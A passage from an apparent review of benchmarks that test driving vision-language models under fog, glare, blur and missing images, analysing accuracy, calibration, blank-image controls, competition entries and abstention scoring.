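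The effect of glare on NuScenes-QA-mini is much clearer. Qwen3.5-9B's score drops by 12.6 ± 3.9 points, even when the uncertainty is calculated as if the clean and glare scores came from unrelated questions. The drops for Gemma and LLaVA under glare are also well beyond chance, and Alpamayo's losses of 4.9 to 6.4 points under glare, blur and occlusion probably are too. Qwen3.5-9B's losses of 0.6 to 1.5 points under the other three corruptions are too small to treat as real effects. DriveFusionQA-4B's largest gain, 2.4 points in fog, is borderline and gives no reason to think that fog helps.

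The other two sets add little evidence. Open Spatial Reasoning has 50 questions, so Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 42% to 50% under glare amounts to four more correct answers. Alpamayo's score of 28.9% on clean images is impossible with 50 questions but matches 13 out of 45, so the scoring seems to have left some answers out. On STRIDE-QA Bench, accuracy on clean images ranged from 8.9% to 18.1%, and some scores rose while others fell when the images were degraded. Gemma rose from 13.1% to 16.7% with motion blur, and it is hard to believe that worse images caused the gain. With 80 comparisons across the four sets, about four should look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

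### Accuracy can hold while confidence loses its value

A car could use a model's confidence to decide when to ignore its answer and slow down instead. This only works if confidence tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. Mammen and colleagues used three measures of confidence:

expected calibration error (ECE) = average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of answers with similar confidence

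Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

AUROC = probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. For AUROC, 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC. For example, a model that is right 35% of the time and gives every answer 35% confidence has zero calibration error, but its confidence does not help identify its mistakes.

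For AUROC, the researchers used a separate confidence score called VAUQ. It combines the uncertainty in the model's word probabilities with a measure of how much the relevant parts of the image contribute to the answer. Some of the NuScenes-QA-mini results were:

| Model and condition | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, clean | 42.1% | 49.5 | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, glare | 29.5% | 63.4 | 60.0% |
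| Qwen3.5-9B, motion blur | 41.5% | 51.9 | 61.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, clean | 44.5% | 29.5 | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, lens occlusion | 44.7% | 29.8 | 60.2% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B, clean | 35.3% | 23.8 | 61.6% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B, glare | 36.4% | 22.0 | 54.9% |

Motion blur barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy but lowered its AUROC by 5.2 points. The blur made the model's mistakes harder to catch, which a carmaker looking only at accuracy would miss. Under glare, DriveFusionQA-4B's accuracy and ECE both improved slightly, but its AUROC fell by 6.7 points.

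Each AUROC here has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so a single drop of 4 or 5 points is only suggestive. However, AUROC fell under all four corruptions for every model except Alpamayo, whose AUROC rose from 51.7% to 60.5% with lens occlusion while its accuracy fell.

Qwen3.5-9B was also far too confident. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or 91.6% on clean images and 92.9% under glare. Its confidence would then have barely changed under glare, although it lost nearly a third of its correct answers.

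On driving theory questions, confidence was close to useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones, even with clean images. AUROC ranged from 49.0% to 56.6%, and with 1,000 questions a value below about 54% is hard to tell from chance.

### An attempt to repair the damage

Mammen and colleagues also tested visual evidence augmentation (VEA), an existing method that needs no extra training. It emphasises the relevant regions of the image, which it finds using the model's attention weights. These weights show how strongly each part of the image feeds into the answer.

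VEA raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy under glare on NuScenes-QA-mini by 5.4 points, less than half of the accuracy lost to glare. It had almost no effect on the model's accuracy under the other corruptions in that dataset. With VEA, Alpamayo gained 3.2 to 8.5 points on NuScenes-QA-mini and 6.7 to 7.8 points on DrivingVQA, but because clean images improved as well as corrupted ones, these gains reflect a better model in general, not a more robust one.

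A higher token limit may also have contributed to the DrivingVQA gains. The paper's settings allowed answers of up to 512 tokens in the VEA run but only 128 in the ordinary runs. A model that was cut off before answering in the ordinary runs would look better with VEA for a reason unrelated to the image.

The method also lowered some scores. LLaVA lost 1.2 to 4.0 points on NuScenes-QA-mini, and Gemma lost 12 points, or six questions, on the clean version of Open Spatial Reasoning. Alpamayo lost 1.3 to 4.1 points on STRIDE-QA Bench. The researchers attribute this last result to VEA adding no information about movement, which many of those questions need. But Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.5 to 8.6 points on the same questions, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

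Confidence measures did not always improve with accuracy. On DrivingVQA, Alpamayo's accuracy rose, but all three of its confidence measures got worse. VEA also takes time, usually under a second per question. On STRIDE-QA Bench, however, it took about 1.3 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 40 metres.

### Rain, snow, night and fog in driving video

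Damage to a single frame might matter less if the model sees several seconds of video, because a car hidden in one frame may be visible in the next. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GRAPE-Bench* with 10,841 corrupted clips and 32,523 multiple-choice questions. About 3,000 of the clips show driving and come from a collection of accident videos. The rest show daily life.

Each clip has a basic, an intermediate and a hard question. The basic question is about something simple, such as whether a pedestrian is present. The intermediate one is about a particular detail or movement. The hard one, such as how many vehicles passed and in what order, requires several observations. An automated pipeline generated and checked nearly all the questions.

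The driving clips got rain, snow, night or fog. The rain and snow consist of layers of moving particles with haze and changed lighting. Rain also adds approximate reflections from a wet road, but the snow stays in the air and never covers the ground. Averaged over 23 open models, the results were:

| Condition | Clean | Corrupted | Drop (points) | Basic questions | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
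| Snow | 70.9% | 61.4% | 9.5 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Rain | 72.0% | 63.2% | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Fog | 72.3% | 63.6% | 8.7 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Night | 72.1% | 65.7% | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Snow was the worst driving condition on average, 0.6 points worse than rain. He and colleagues caution that they tested each condition on different videos and at only one strength, so the ranking applies only to these clips and settings. Heavier fog could easily have been worst. The ranking also varied by model, with GLM-4.1V-Thinking losing more in fog (12.6 points) than in snow (11.9).

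The larger drop on basic questions is more surprising. He and colleagues note that models start with lower scores on hard questions and so have less room to fall, but their published scores show that this explains only part of the gap. In snow, average accuracy fell from about 83% to 69% on basic questions and from about 61% to 55% on hard ones, so the models kept 83% of their basic score and 89% of their hard score. They kept 76% of their lead over guessing among four options on basic questions and 82% on hard ones.

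These basic questions may also matter more for safety. He and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rate, from 0 to 100, how relevant to safety each question was in a separate set based on real driving videos. Basic questions averaged 73.0, intermediate ones 64.9 and hard ones 51.5. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, ranked the questions in nearly the same order. Both models read only the questions and answer options, and no driving expert checked their ratings.

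Larger models generally scored higher, but they did not reliably lose fewer points under corruption. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 0.8-billion-parameter model lost 10.4 points overall, the 2-billion one lost 11.3 and the 27-billion one lost 7.9. All 23 models lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points.

The name of a corruption is a poor guide to how much it lowers scores. On the daily-life clips, dirty or obscured glass lowered scores by 20.1 points on average, the largest drop for every model, while overexposure lowered them by only 5.7. On NuScenes-QA-mini, by contrast, four of Mammen and colleagues' five models scored lower with a spot of glare than with blurred patches on the lens. Scores probably depend more on how strong a corruption is and where in the image it falls than on its type.

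### What won the RoboSense Challenge

The RoboSense Challenge, a 2025 robotics competition, had a track for answering driving questions about damaged images. The track was based on DriveBench, the test set by Xie and colleagues. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *The RoboSense Challenge* that teams competed in two phases with different test questions, and that the second phase counted for 80% of the final score. The score combined accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a language model's grades for written answers.

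| Entry | Model used | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQL | InternVL3-8B | 63.4 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| UCAS-CSU | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.1 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| AutoRobots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| CVML | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.4 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| UQMM | Senna-VLM | 53.3 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Organisers' baseline | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.5 | 43.7 | 43.5 |

The winning team pretrained a fairly small model on answers generated by a larger one, joined the six camera views in a fixed order, balanced the question types and included corrupted images in training. It then chose each answer by a vote among several versions of the model. UQMM also trained on corrupted images, and AutoRobots trained its model on driving answers with written reasoning.

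UCAS-CSU sorted the questions by type and gave each type its own prompt, with an explanation of where the cameras point. *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning* (2025) describes an entry with this design and reports a Phase 2 average of 58.96, about two points above UCAS-CSU's official figure.

The fourth-placed CVML entry shows how a score on damaged images can rise without any improvement in the model's vision. In *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) describe writing the human-made nuScenes labels for each scene into the prompt. One line described a motorcycle without a rider, about 7.3 metres away, at the front left. They also told the model that no objects existed other than those listed. They drew boxes around the labelled objects, enlarged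 the one in question and added the car's own speed and heading.

With such a list, fog hardly affects the answer to whether there is a motorcycle. A car on the road has no human labels for what is in front of it, so it would have to make the list with its own sensors and detectors, which fog may also impair.

In Yu and colleagues' own tests, most of the improvement came from writing separate prompts for each question type, not from the labels and boxes. The plain 32-billion-parameter model scored 52.8 in Phase 2. A new prompt with the car's speed and heading raised the score to 56.9, the labels and boxes raised it to 58.2, and the separate prompts raised it to 67.4. But the team's official score was 52.9, about the same as the plain model's score in their own tests. Neither paper explains the gap, much of which comes from the prediction questions, where Yu and colleagues report 85.4% and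 the official table lists 49.6%.

CVML's official lead over the baseline is also less impressive than it looks, because it is smaller than the gain from using a larger model. In Yu and colleagues' tests, replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion one, with no other change, added about 12 points.

The "Corruption" column in the official results appears to score multiple-choice questions about the image damage itself, such as what kind it is. TQL scored 100% on these questions and the baseline 81.7%. A model can recognise fog and still miss a pedestrian in it. Yu and colleagues describe their high score on these questions as "96% accuracy under severe visual corruption", which could be misread as accuracy on all driving questions about damaged images.

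When images were corrupted, the team marked the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight road seem to meet. Scores on the corruption questions rose from 82.7% to 96.2%, but scores on planning questions about the whole scene fell from 52.2 to 29.7. The team also found that longer answers tended to get higher grades, and that the grader marked "A" as wrong but accepted "A" followed by the text of the option. Some of the differences between teams may therefore come from how they phrased their answers.

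The competition shows that training and prompting can raise scores on a test with damaged images. The organisers did not publish scores for the same questions with clean images, so the results don't show how much robustness any team gained.

### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

He and colleagues also collected 572 real driving videos, with 190 recorded in rain, 109 in snow, 153 at night, 100 in fog and 20 in other conditions. Human annotators wrote or revised three questions for each video.

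Some models' rankings reversed between artificial and real conditions. MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored higher than Cosmos-Reason2-8B in all four artificial conditions and lower in all four real ones. In rain, it was about 3.5 points ahead with artificial raindrops and 6.3 behind with real ones. Gemma 4-31B likewise led Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in artificial weather and trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 in real weather.

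Weather is only one of the differences between the two sets. The artificial clips come from accident videos and have mostly machine-written questions, whereas the real clips show other roads and have human-checked questions. The same reversal might appear even if all the videos were clear. He and colleagues accept this and describe it as a broader shift in the data.

Across all 23 models, the overall artificial and real scores still rank the models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Artificial tests are therefore useful for telling strong models from weak ones, though a ranking on clean video might be just as useful. The correlation is little evidence that an artificial drop of 9 points means a real drop of the same size. The real drop can't be calculated because the real videos have no clear-weather counterparts.

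A training experiment by He and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Training Qwen3.5-9B on artificial clips raised its accuracy on the real videos from 76.7% to 81.1%, with gains in all four conditions. They did not test training on clean clips alone, so some of the gain may come from practice with this type of question. Longer training at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) raised accuracy on artificial clips from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered it on real ones from 77.8% to 75.0%. A model can evidently learn features of the artificial weather that do not carry over to real videos.

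Three other recent test sets, all mentioned by Mammen and colleagues, could help. USB covers 20 kinds of artificial damage in unstructured driving situations, AWDB contains videos of winter driving, and ObsDriveBench combines cameras with radar and laser measurements in real fog, rain, snow and low light. ObsDriveBench has 28,136 questions and is the largest of the real-weather sets that He and colleagues list. Its radar data might show whether a model can make up for what the camera loses.

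The real videos also provide a test of commercial models from 2026:

| Model | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog | All videos | Basic questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 94.0% | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 93.7% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 83.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 93.0% | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.7% | 79.8% | 83.2% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 87.9% |
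| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (open) | 81.9% | 81.7% | 82.4% | 89.3% | 83.2% | 89.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% | 91.0% | 78.6% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 73.7% | 74.9% | 77.3% | 84.0% | 76.7% | 82.0% |

The best of these models score well above the small models that most of the other evidence covers. They also score highest on the 100 fog videos, probably because those videos or their questions are easier. Kimi K3 beats Qwen3.8-Flash-Next overall but is 2.8 points behind it on the basic questions, so the overall score is a poor guide to how well a model makes the simple judgments a driver needs most.

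Even GPT-5.6 Sol answered 14.7% of the basic questions about rain wrongly. He et al. did not test the commercial models on the artificial clips and their clean originals, so it is unknown how many of those errors the rain caused.

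## Whether a stable score means that the model uses the image

A driving VLM can keep its score in fog because it still recognises the road, or because its answers never depended much on the image. Xie and colleagues built their benchmark, DriveBench, to tell these explanations apart. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The models' scores barely fall when the images are damaged.
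2. The scores also barely fall when there is no image at all.
3. Stable scores on damaged images are therefore not evidence that the models see well through the damage.

The conclusion follows for any model that meets both premises. In DriveBench's own results, however, half of the twelve models fail the second one.

### What DriveBench tests

Xie and colleagues released DriveBench in January 2025 and published the final version at ICCV, a computer vision conference, that October. They took 200 moments from the DriveLM data, each with images from six cameras, and made 15 damaged versions of every image. Including the originals, there are 200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200 images. In a seventeenth setting, the blank-image test, the model gets the same question with a black image.

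The benchmark has 20,498 question-answer pairs, but Xie and colleagues base their main results on 1,261 of them. The others mention the corruption or ask about it. The 1,261 consist of 600 planning questions, 400 perception questions, 200 behaviour questions and 61 prediction questions. All the behaviour questions and half of the perception questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need written answers.

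Of the twelve models, one is commercial (GPT-4o), nine are open general-purpose models, and two (DriveLM and Dolphins) had extra training on driving data. People also answered the multiple-choice questions for 15 of the 200 moments.

The multiple-choice perception questions provide the clearest evidence. Each asks whether the object at given coordinates is going ahead, turning left or turning right, and "going ahead" is the correct answer to half of them.

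### Scores with damaged images and with none

The table shows accuracy on these 200 questions. The third column is the average of the published accuracies for the 15 corruptions. The last two columns are corrected for guessing, with a chance level of one in three.

| | Clean | Corrupted (mean) | No image | Clean, corrected | No image, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (15 questions) | 93.3% | 60.9% | – | 90.0% | – |
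| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 55.7% | 23.5% | 40.0% | −14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.7% | 59.5% | 38.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 38.5% | 34.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.5% | 56.6% | 23.5% | 34.8% | −14.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0% | 44.1% | 34.5% | 32.5% | 1.8% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 48.6% | 17.5% | 31.8% | −23.8% |
| Oryx | 51.0% | 47.4% | 19.0% | 26.5% | −21.5% |
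| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| DriveLM | 40.0% | 38.8% | 23.0% | 10.0% | −15.5% |

Dolphins, which is not in the table, scored below 10% in every condition, so its stability means nothing.

The first premise mostly holds. Only LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 lost more than five points on average. Most of Qwen2-VL-72B's loss came from two corruptions, a crashed camera and lost frames, which turn some images black. Over the other 13 corruptions, the model averaged 59.0%, a point below its score on clean images.

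Human accuracy fell by about a third on the damaged images, which suggests that the corruptions removed useful information. If it had not fallen, stable model scores would have been unremarkable. In fog, people answered 5 of 15 questions correctly, while GPT-4o scored 61.0%. It would be surprising if GPT-4o could see through fog that much better than people can.

The second premise holds for GPT-4o, Phi-3.5, Qwen2-VL-7B and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4o got one more question right without the image than with it. The premise fails for LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL-72B, InternVL2, Phi-3, Oryx and DriveLM. Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT lost 20.5 points and Qwen2-VL-72B lost 36.5.

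The premise looks stronger than this in the main paper because its table of blank-image results covers only seven models, three of which lost a lot of accuracy. Xie and colleagues explain in an early version of the paper that the table includes only models that beat random guessing on clean images. But it omits InternVL2 and DriveLM, which both beat random guessing on perception and behaviour questions.

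### What a fall to 23.5% can and cannot show

The one-in-three correction is too generous to models that favour the most common answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time, whatever the image showed, and still has a corrected score of 25%. Suppose a model guesses blind and says "going ahead" for a share q of the questions. If left and right turns are equally common in the answers, its expected accuracy is

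0.5 × q + 0.25 × (1 − q)

This is 33% for a model that picks all three options equally often, 50% for one that always answers "going ahead" and 25% for one that never does. Phi-3 and Oryx scored below 25% without an image. The most likely reason is that many of their replies contained none of the options, perhaps because they stated that the object was not visible.

A large fall in the blank-image test shows that a model responds to a missing image, but not how much the image contributed to its clean score. A model that answered "going ahead" for every real image and refused to answer for every black one would fall from 50% to zero without recognising a single turning car. Qwen2-VL-72B's clean score is 10 points above what always answering "going ahead" would score, with a 95% interval of about ±7 points, so it probably did recognise some turns. InternVL2's clean score is 6.5 points above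 that baseline, which is too small a difference to be sure that it did.

GPT-4o's nearly unchanged score also does not prove that it ignored the images. It got 118 questions right with the image and 119 without, but these could be largely different questions. Some of its written answers clearly draw on the image. For one darkened scene, its answer mentioned the low light, a bus and a pedestrian. The blank-image test supports only the claim that having the image did not raise GPT-4o's score on these 200 questions.

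The behaviour questions provide little evidence about whether the models use the image. They have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-4o scored only 25.5% with clean images and 24.0% without them. Qwen2-VL-72B rose from 23.0% with clean images to 36.5% without them, evidently because its answers with the images were worse than guesses from the text.

### Clues in the questions and the answer key

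The wording of the questions partly explains the blind scores. A typical question names the camera and gives the object's position in the image, such as (480, 520). A model can infer that an object near the middle of the front camera's view is probably a vehicle in the same lane, and that such vehicles are usually going ahead. Xie and colleagues plotted Qwen2-VL-7B's blind answers by camera and position, and concluded that the model could use these clues to guess.

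They then removed the clue by drawing a red box around the object and asking about "the object inside red bounding box". Without an image, there was now nothing to reason from, and Qwen2-VL-7B always answered "going ahead":

| Qwen2-VL-7B, perception questions | Clean | No image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the question | 59.0% | 56.5% | 2.5 points |
| Red box in the image | 56.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 points |
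| Coordinates, with earlier frames added | 61.0% | 51.5% | 9.5 points |

The coordinates seem to have raised the blind model's score by about 6.5 points, or 13 questions. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which the model also got earlier frames from the same cameras. Xie and colleagues conclude that the extra frames didn't solve the problem, since the blind score was still above 50%. But 51.5% is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer, and the benefit of having images grew from 2.5 points to 9.5. It is hard to tell from a single still whether a car is turning, so the single-image test may understate how much these models can use what they see. With only 200 questions, all of these differences are uncertain.

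The second reason a model can answer correctly without using the image is that some answers are much more common than others. In the original DriveLM data, the car goes straight in 78.6% of the correct answers to behaviour questions. According to the early version of the paper, always choosing "going straight" could score over 70%, but this applies only to the steering half of the answer. Each option also gives a speed, and the most common combination in the training data, going straight and not moving, accounts for 22% of the answers.

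The imbalance is a much better shortcut on the perception questions, as DriveLM's own model shows. Xie and colleagues trained it on the unbalanced DriveLM data and tested it before any rebalancing:

| DriveLM's model on DriveLM data | Perception | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.6% | 58.8% |
| Black images | 64.9% | 28.2% |
| No visual features | 90.7% | 35.9% |
| Humans | 93.3% | 69.5% |

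Without any input from the vision encoder, the model still answered 90.7% of the perception questions correctly, close to the human score. Its score on behaviour questions fell by 23 points, so it must have been using the images for those.

How researchers remove the image also affects the score. The perception score was 26 points lower with black images than with no visual features. A black image still produces image tokens, which may be unlike any in the training data and may disrupt the answer. A lower score on black images can therefore reflect both the loss of information and the effect of unfamiliar input.

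DriveBench reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. Xie and colleagues deliberately kept "going ahead" as the most common perception answer because it is common on real roads. Reporting accuracy separately for cars that go ahead, turn left and turn right would make it obvious when a model always gives the same answer; LLaVA-1.5, for example, would score 100%, 0% and 0%.

### Marks for plausible writing

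A model can earn marks for written answers without using the image, because advice such as keeping a safe distance and watching for pedestrians suits most streets. The grader in DriveBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo, didn't see the image. GPT-4o's average grade for planning questions was 75.8 out of 100 with clean images and 73.2 with no images, and its grade for prediction questions fell only from 51.3 to 49.1.

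In one planning example, a motorcycle is behind and to the left of the car. With the image, Qwen2-VL-72B misidentified it as a stop sign, recommended stopping and got 43 points. Without the image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping and got 77. Both recommendations were wrong according to the grader's comment on one of the answers, which gave the correct action as keeping the same speed, yet the answer without the image scored higher.

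The marking scheme for multiple-choice questions gives 50 points for the right option and 50 for the explanation. People chose options without explaining them, so their average grade was only 47.7 even though they answered 93.3% of questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of its questions correctly and averaged 41.9. Judged by grades alone, GPT-4o would seem nearly as good as a person.

However, answers given without images did not always get high grades. On prediction questions, Qwen2-VL-72B's grade fell from 49.4 to 5.6 without images, and Phi-3.5's fell from 45.1 to 4.9. Yet Phi-3.5's score did not drop on the multiple-choice questions, and its planning grade rose from 31.9 to 46.3. Whether a model appears to use the images can therefore depend on the type of question. The prediction results are the least certain of these because they cover only 61 questions.

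### Telling the model about the damage

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect that their images were corrupted. They mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day", and compared accuracy on the perception questions with and without this hint. With the hint, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by an average of 19.6 points over the 15 corruptions, and GPT-4o's fell by about 8. Some replies were that the object's motion could not be determined. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy barely changed, as might be expected, since it always gives the same answer.

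They interpret this as awareness that the models express only when prompted. But reading about a problem with the image could also make a model more cautious without it checking the image. Naming the brightness corruption lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.7 points, even though brightening alone had not lowered it. The published results don't include the obvious control, which is to mention snow in a question about a clean image.

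In a more direct test, the models had to name the type of corruption. LLaVA-1.5-13B got 79.8% right for motion and zoom blur, although it had ignored the image when answering the perception questions. Information about the image may therefore reach a model without affecting its answer about the road. But LLaVA-1.5-13B scored only 15.5% for lens problems and for transmission errors, so it may simply have tended to answer "blur".

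The team used this ability in a repair method called Robust Agentic Utilization. A VLM identifies the corruption and chooses a matching image-restoration tool, and a separate network then detects objects in the restored image. For one such network, BEVFormer, average detection precision over six corruptions rose from 20.1 to 25.1 out of 100, compared with 41.6 on clean images. Nearly all of the net gain came from snow, where precision rose from 6.2 to 33.0. The method made detection worse on images with reduced colour depth. The experiment tested only object detection, so it doesn't show whether restored images would improve a VLM's own answers.

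### Objections to the DriveBench results

The choice of questions could have affected the result in either direction. In the early version, Xie and colleagues say they gave priority to cases that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, as a sign that a single image contained enough information. They removed many turning cars whose movement was visible only from an indicator light or over several seconds. This selection probably raised GPT-4o's clean score, making it harder for the blind score to match. But if GPT-4o got some of those cases right by guessing "going ahead", the selection also favoured questions that are easy to guess. Either way, comparing GPT-4o with the other models on these questions isn't quite fair.

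The human sample was also small. Fourteen right answers out of 15 give a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 99%, and five out of 15 in fog give 15% to 58%. These intervals don't overlap, so fog almost certainly made the questions harder for people. The smaller drops, such as from 93.3% to 80.0% in rain, amount to two questions.

A more serious limit is that one dataset can't show whether a model scores well without images because of the model or because of the questions. Xie and colleagues repeated the test with four models on BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes in which the model chooses suitable actions. They scored it with F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen actions. Without images, Phi-3.5 fell from 29.1 to 15.4, Qwen2-VL-7B from 20.7 to 15.4 and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 27.0 to 17.6. On DriveBench's perception questions, all three had kept their scores or lost very little when the images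 were removed.

The paper describes the BDD-OIA scores under corruption as close to the clean ones. On average across the five corruptions tested, this is true of Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 21.1, but not of Phi-3.5, which fell to 21.3. Snow alone lowered both models almost to their scores with no image, 16.2 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 15.7 for Phi-3.5. On this dataset, Phi-3.5 meets neither premise and Qwen2-VL-7B meets only the first.

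All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones give mixed results. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests region-specific driving knowledge, compares normal, blurred and missing images. Gemma3-12B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 11 to 17 points without the image but only 1 to 4 with moderate blur. LLaVA-1.6-7B's score varied by about two points across the three conditions. LLaVA-1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT, had lost 20.5 points on DriveBench, though the two tests may have used different versions of it.

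Some newer tests are nearly as easy to answer without images as the original DriveLM questions. In *DriveAction* (2025), a test of driving decisions, GPT-4o scored 88.8% with all the information, 86.5% without images and 81.0% with neither images nor the accompanying language information. At most about 8 of its 89 points therefore depended on information about the scene. Gangisetty and colleagues found the same problem in their six newer open models, which relied strongly on language and made confident decisions without images.

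### When the best answer is "cannot tell"

When fog or a black frame hides the information needed to answer a question, a model that picks an option is guessing, even if it is right. DriveBench counts "cannot tell" as wrong, which favours guessing. Without an image, GPT-4o scored 59.5% and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 23.5%, but if Qwen2-VL-72B's low score came from refusals, its responses were more appropriate than GPT-4o's.

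A different scoring rule would change the ranking. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs w points and "cannot tell" earns nothing. With a probability p of being right, a model should answer only if

p > w / (1 + w)

If a wrong answer loses three points (w = 3), a model should answer only when its answer has at least a 75% chance of being correct. GPT-4o's blind answers would then score 59.5 − 3 × 40.5 = −62 points per hundred questions, while a model that always refused would score zero. The right value of w depends on what the car does with the answer, since a wrong answer about a parked car's colour matters much less than one about a pedestrian.

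A model that refuses every question gives the car no information even on a clear day, so a useful test has to reward answers when there is enough evidence and refusals when there isn't. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) does this by asking each question twice, with undamaged images both times. The first time, the model gets all the camera views and moments it needs. The second time, at least one of these is missing, although the object in question is often still visible. For example, a single photograph of a car may not show whether it is moving.

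A model passes a pair if it answers correctly the first time and abstains the second. Always answering and always abstaining both score zero. The main test has 2,830 pairs from 38 nuScenes scenes:

| Model | Right with enough evidence | Answered anyway without it | Abstained although it had enough | Passed the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 6.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 11.8% | 17.4% |
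| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 17.4% | 14.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 6.6% | 8.6% |

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% of the motion questions correctly when it had enough evidence, but it passed only 1.1% of the pairs because it almost never abstained on the questions it had got right once the evidence was gone. An ordinary accuracy test would have recorded only the 83.2%.

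Qwen3-VL-8B correctly marked every object the question depended on for 52.2% of these motion questions, so finding the right object was not the main obstacle. Locating a car in an image is evidently a different skill from knowing whether the image is enough to judge the car's movement.

Nguyen and colleagues found that training on matched pairs helped a great deal. After training, Gemma-4-12B answered without enough evidence in only 0.4% of cases and passed 81.2% of the pairs, while Qwen3-VL-8B passed 82.9%. Both models also became more accurate when they had enough evidence, so they had not just learned to refuse.

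The test scenes weren't in the training data, but the kinds of missing evidence were the same as in training. A model could learn to abstain when it gets fewer views or moments than usual, without learning to judge what an image shows. Every image was also undamaged, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained models would abstain in heavy fog, when all the images are present but show very little.

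### Reading the three scores together

Clean, corrupted and blank-image scores for the same questions can separate robust sight from guessing, as long as the clean score is well above what a model could get blind. A cautious estimate of that blind level, B, is the higher of the model's blank-image score and the score for always giving the most common answer. Using only the blank-image score would give a model credit for refusing black images. The share of the visual lead that survives the damage is then

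(corrupted score − B) / (clean score − B)

On DriveBench, B is 50% for people, and they kept (60.9 − 50) / (93.3 − 50), or about 25%, of their lead over B. Qwen2-VL-72B kept 57%, or 90% excluding the two corruptions that turn images black. But its lead on clean images is only 10 ± 7 points, so neither figure is precise enough to show that it copes with damaged images better than people do. The formula gives no meaningful result for GPT-4o because its score on clean images is slightly below B.

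| Pattern | Likely reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and corrupted scores similar, blank score much lower | The model uses the image and copes with the damage | Gemma3-12B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B with moderate blur |
| Corrupted score well below clean, blank score lower still | The model uses the image, but the damage hurts it | LLaVA-NeXT on DriveBench |
| All three scores similar | The image adds nothing to the score | GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 on DriveBench's perception questions |
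| Blank score below guessing | The model probably refuses or gives unusable replies, so its answers need checking | Phi-3 and Oryx on DriveBench |
| Clean score no better than guessing | The test can't show whether the model uses the image | GPT-4o on DriveBench's behaviour questions |

Even the first pattern could mean either that models cope with the damage or that they rarely use the detail it removes. *GeoDrive-Bench* favours the second explanation, that models read the coarse layout of a scene but rarely depend on fine detail. Moderate blur leaves the layout intact, so a model could keep its score while missing a small object that a driver would notice on a clear day. Questions about small or distant objects would better test whether the model had coped with the damage.

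A picture of a different street would also be a harder control than a black image, because the model couldn't detect the swap from a missing picture. If its answers stayed the same, they would not have depended on the original image.

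## Rare road situations

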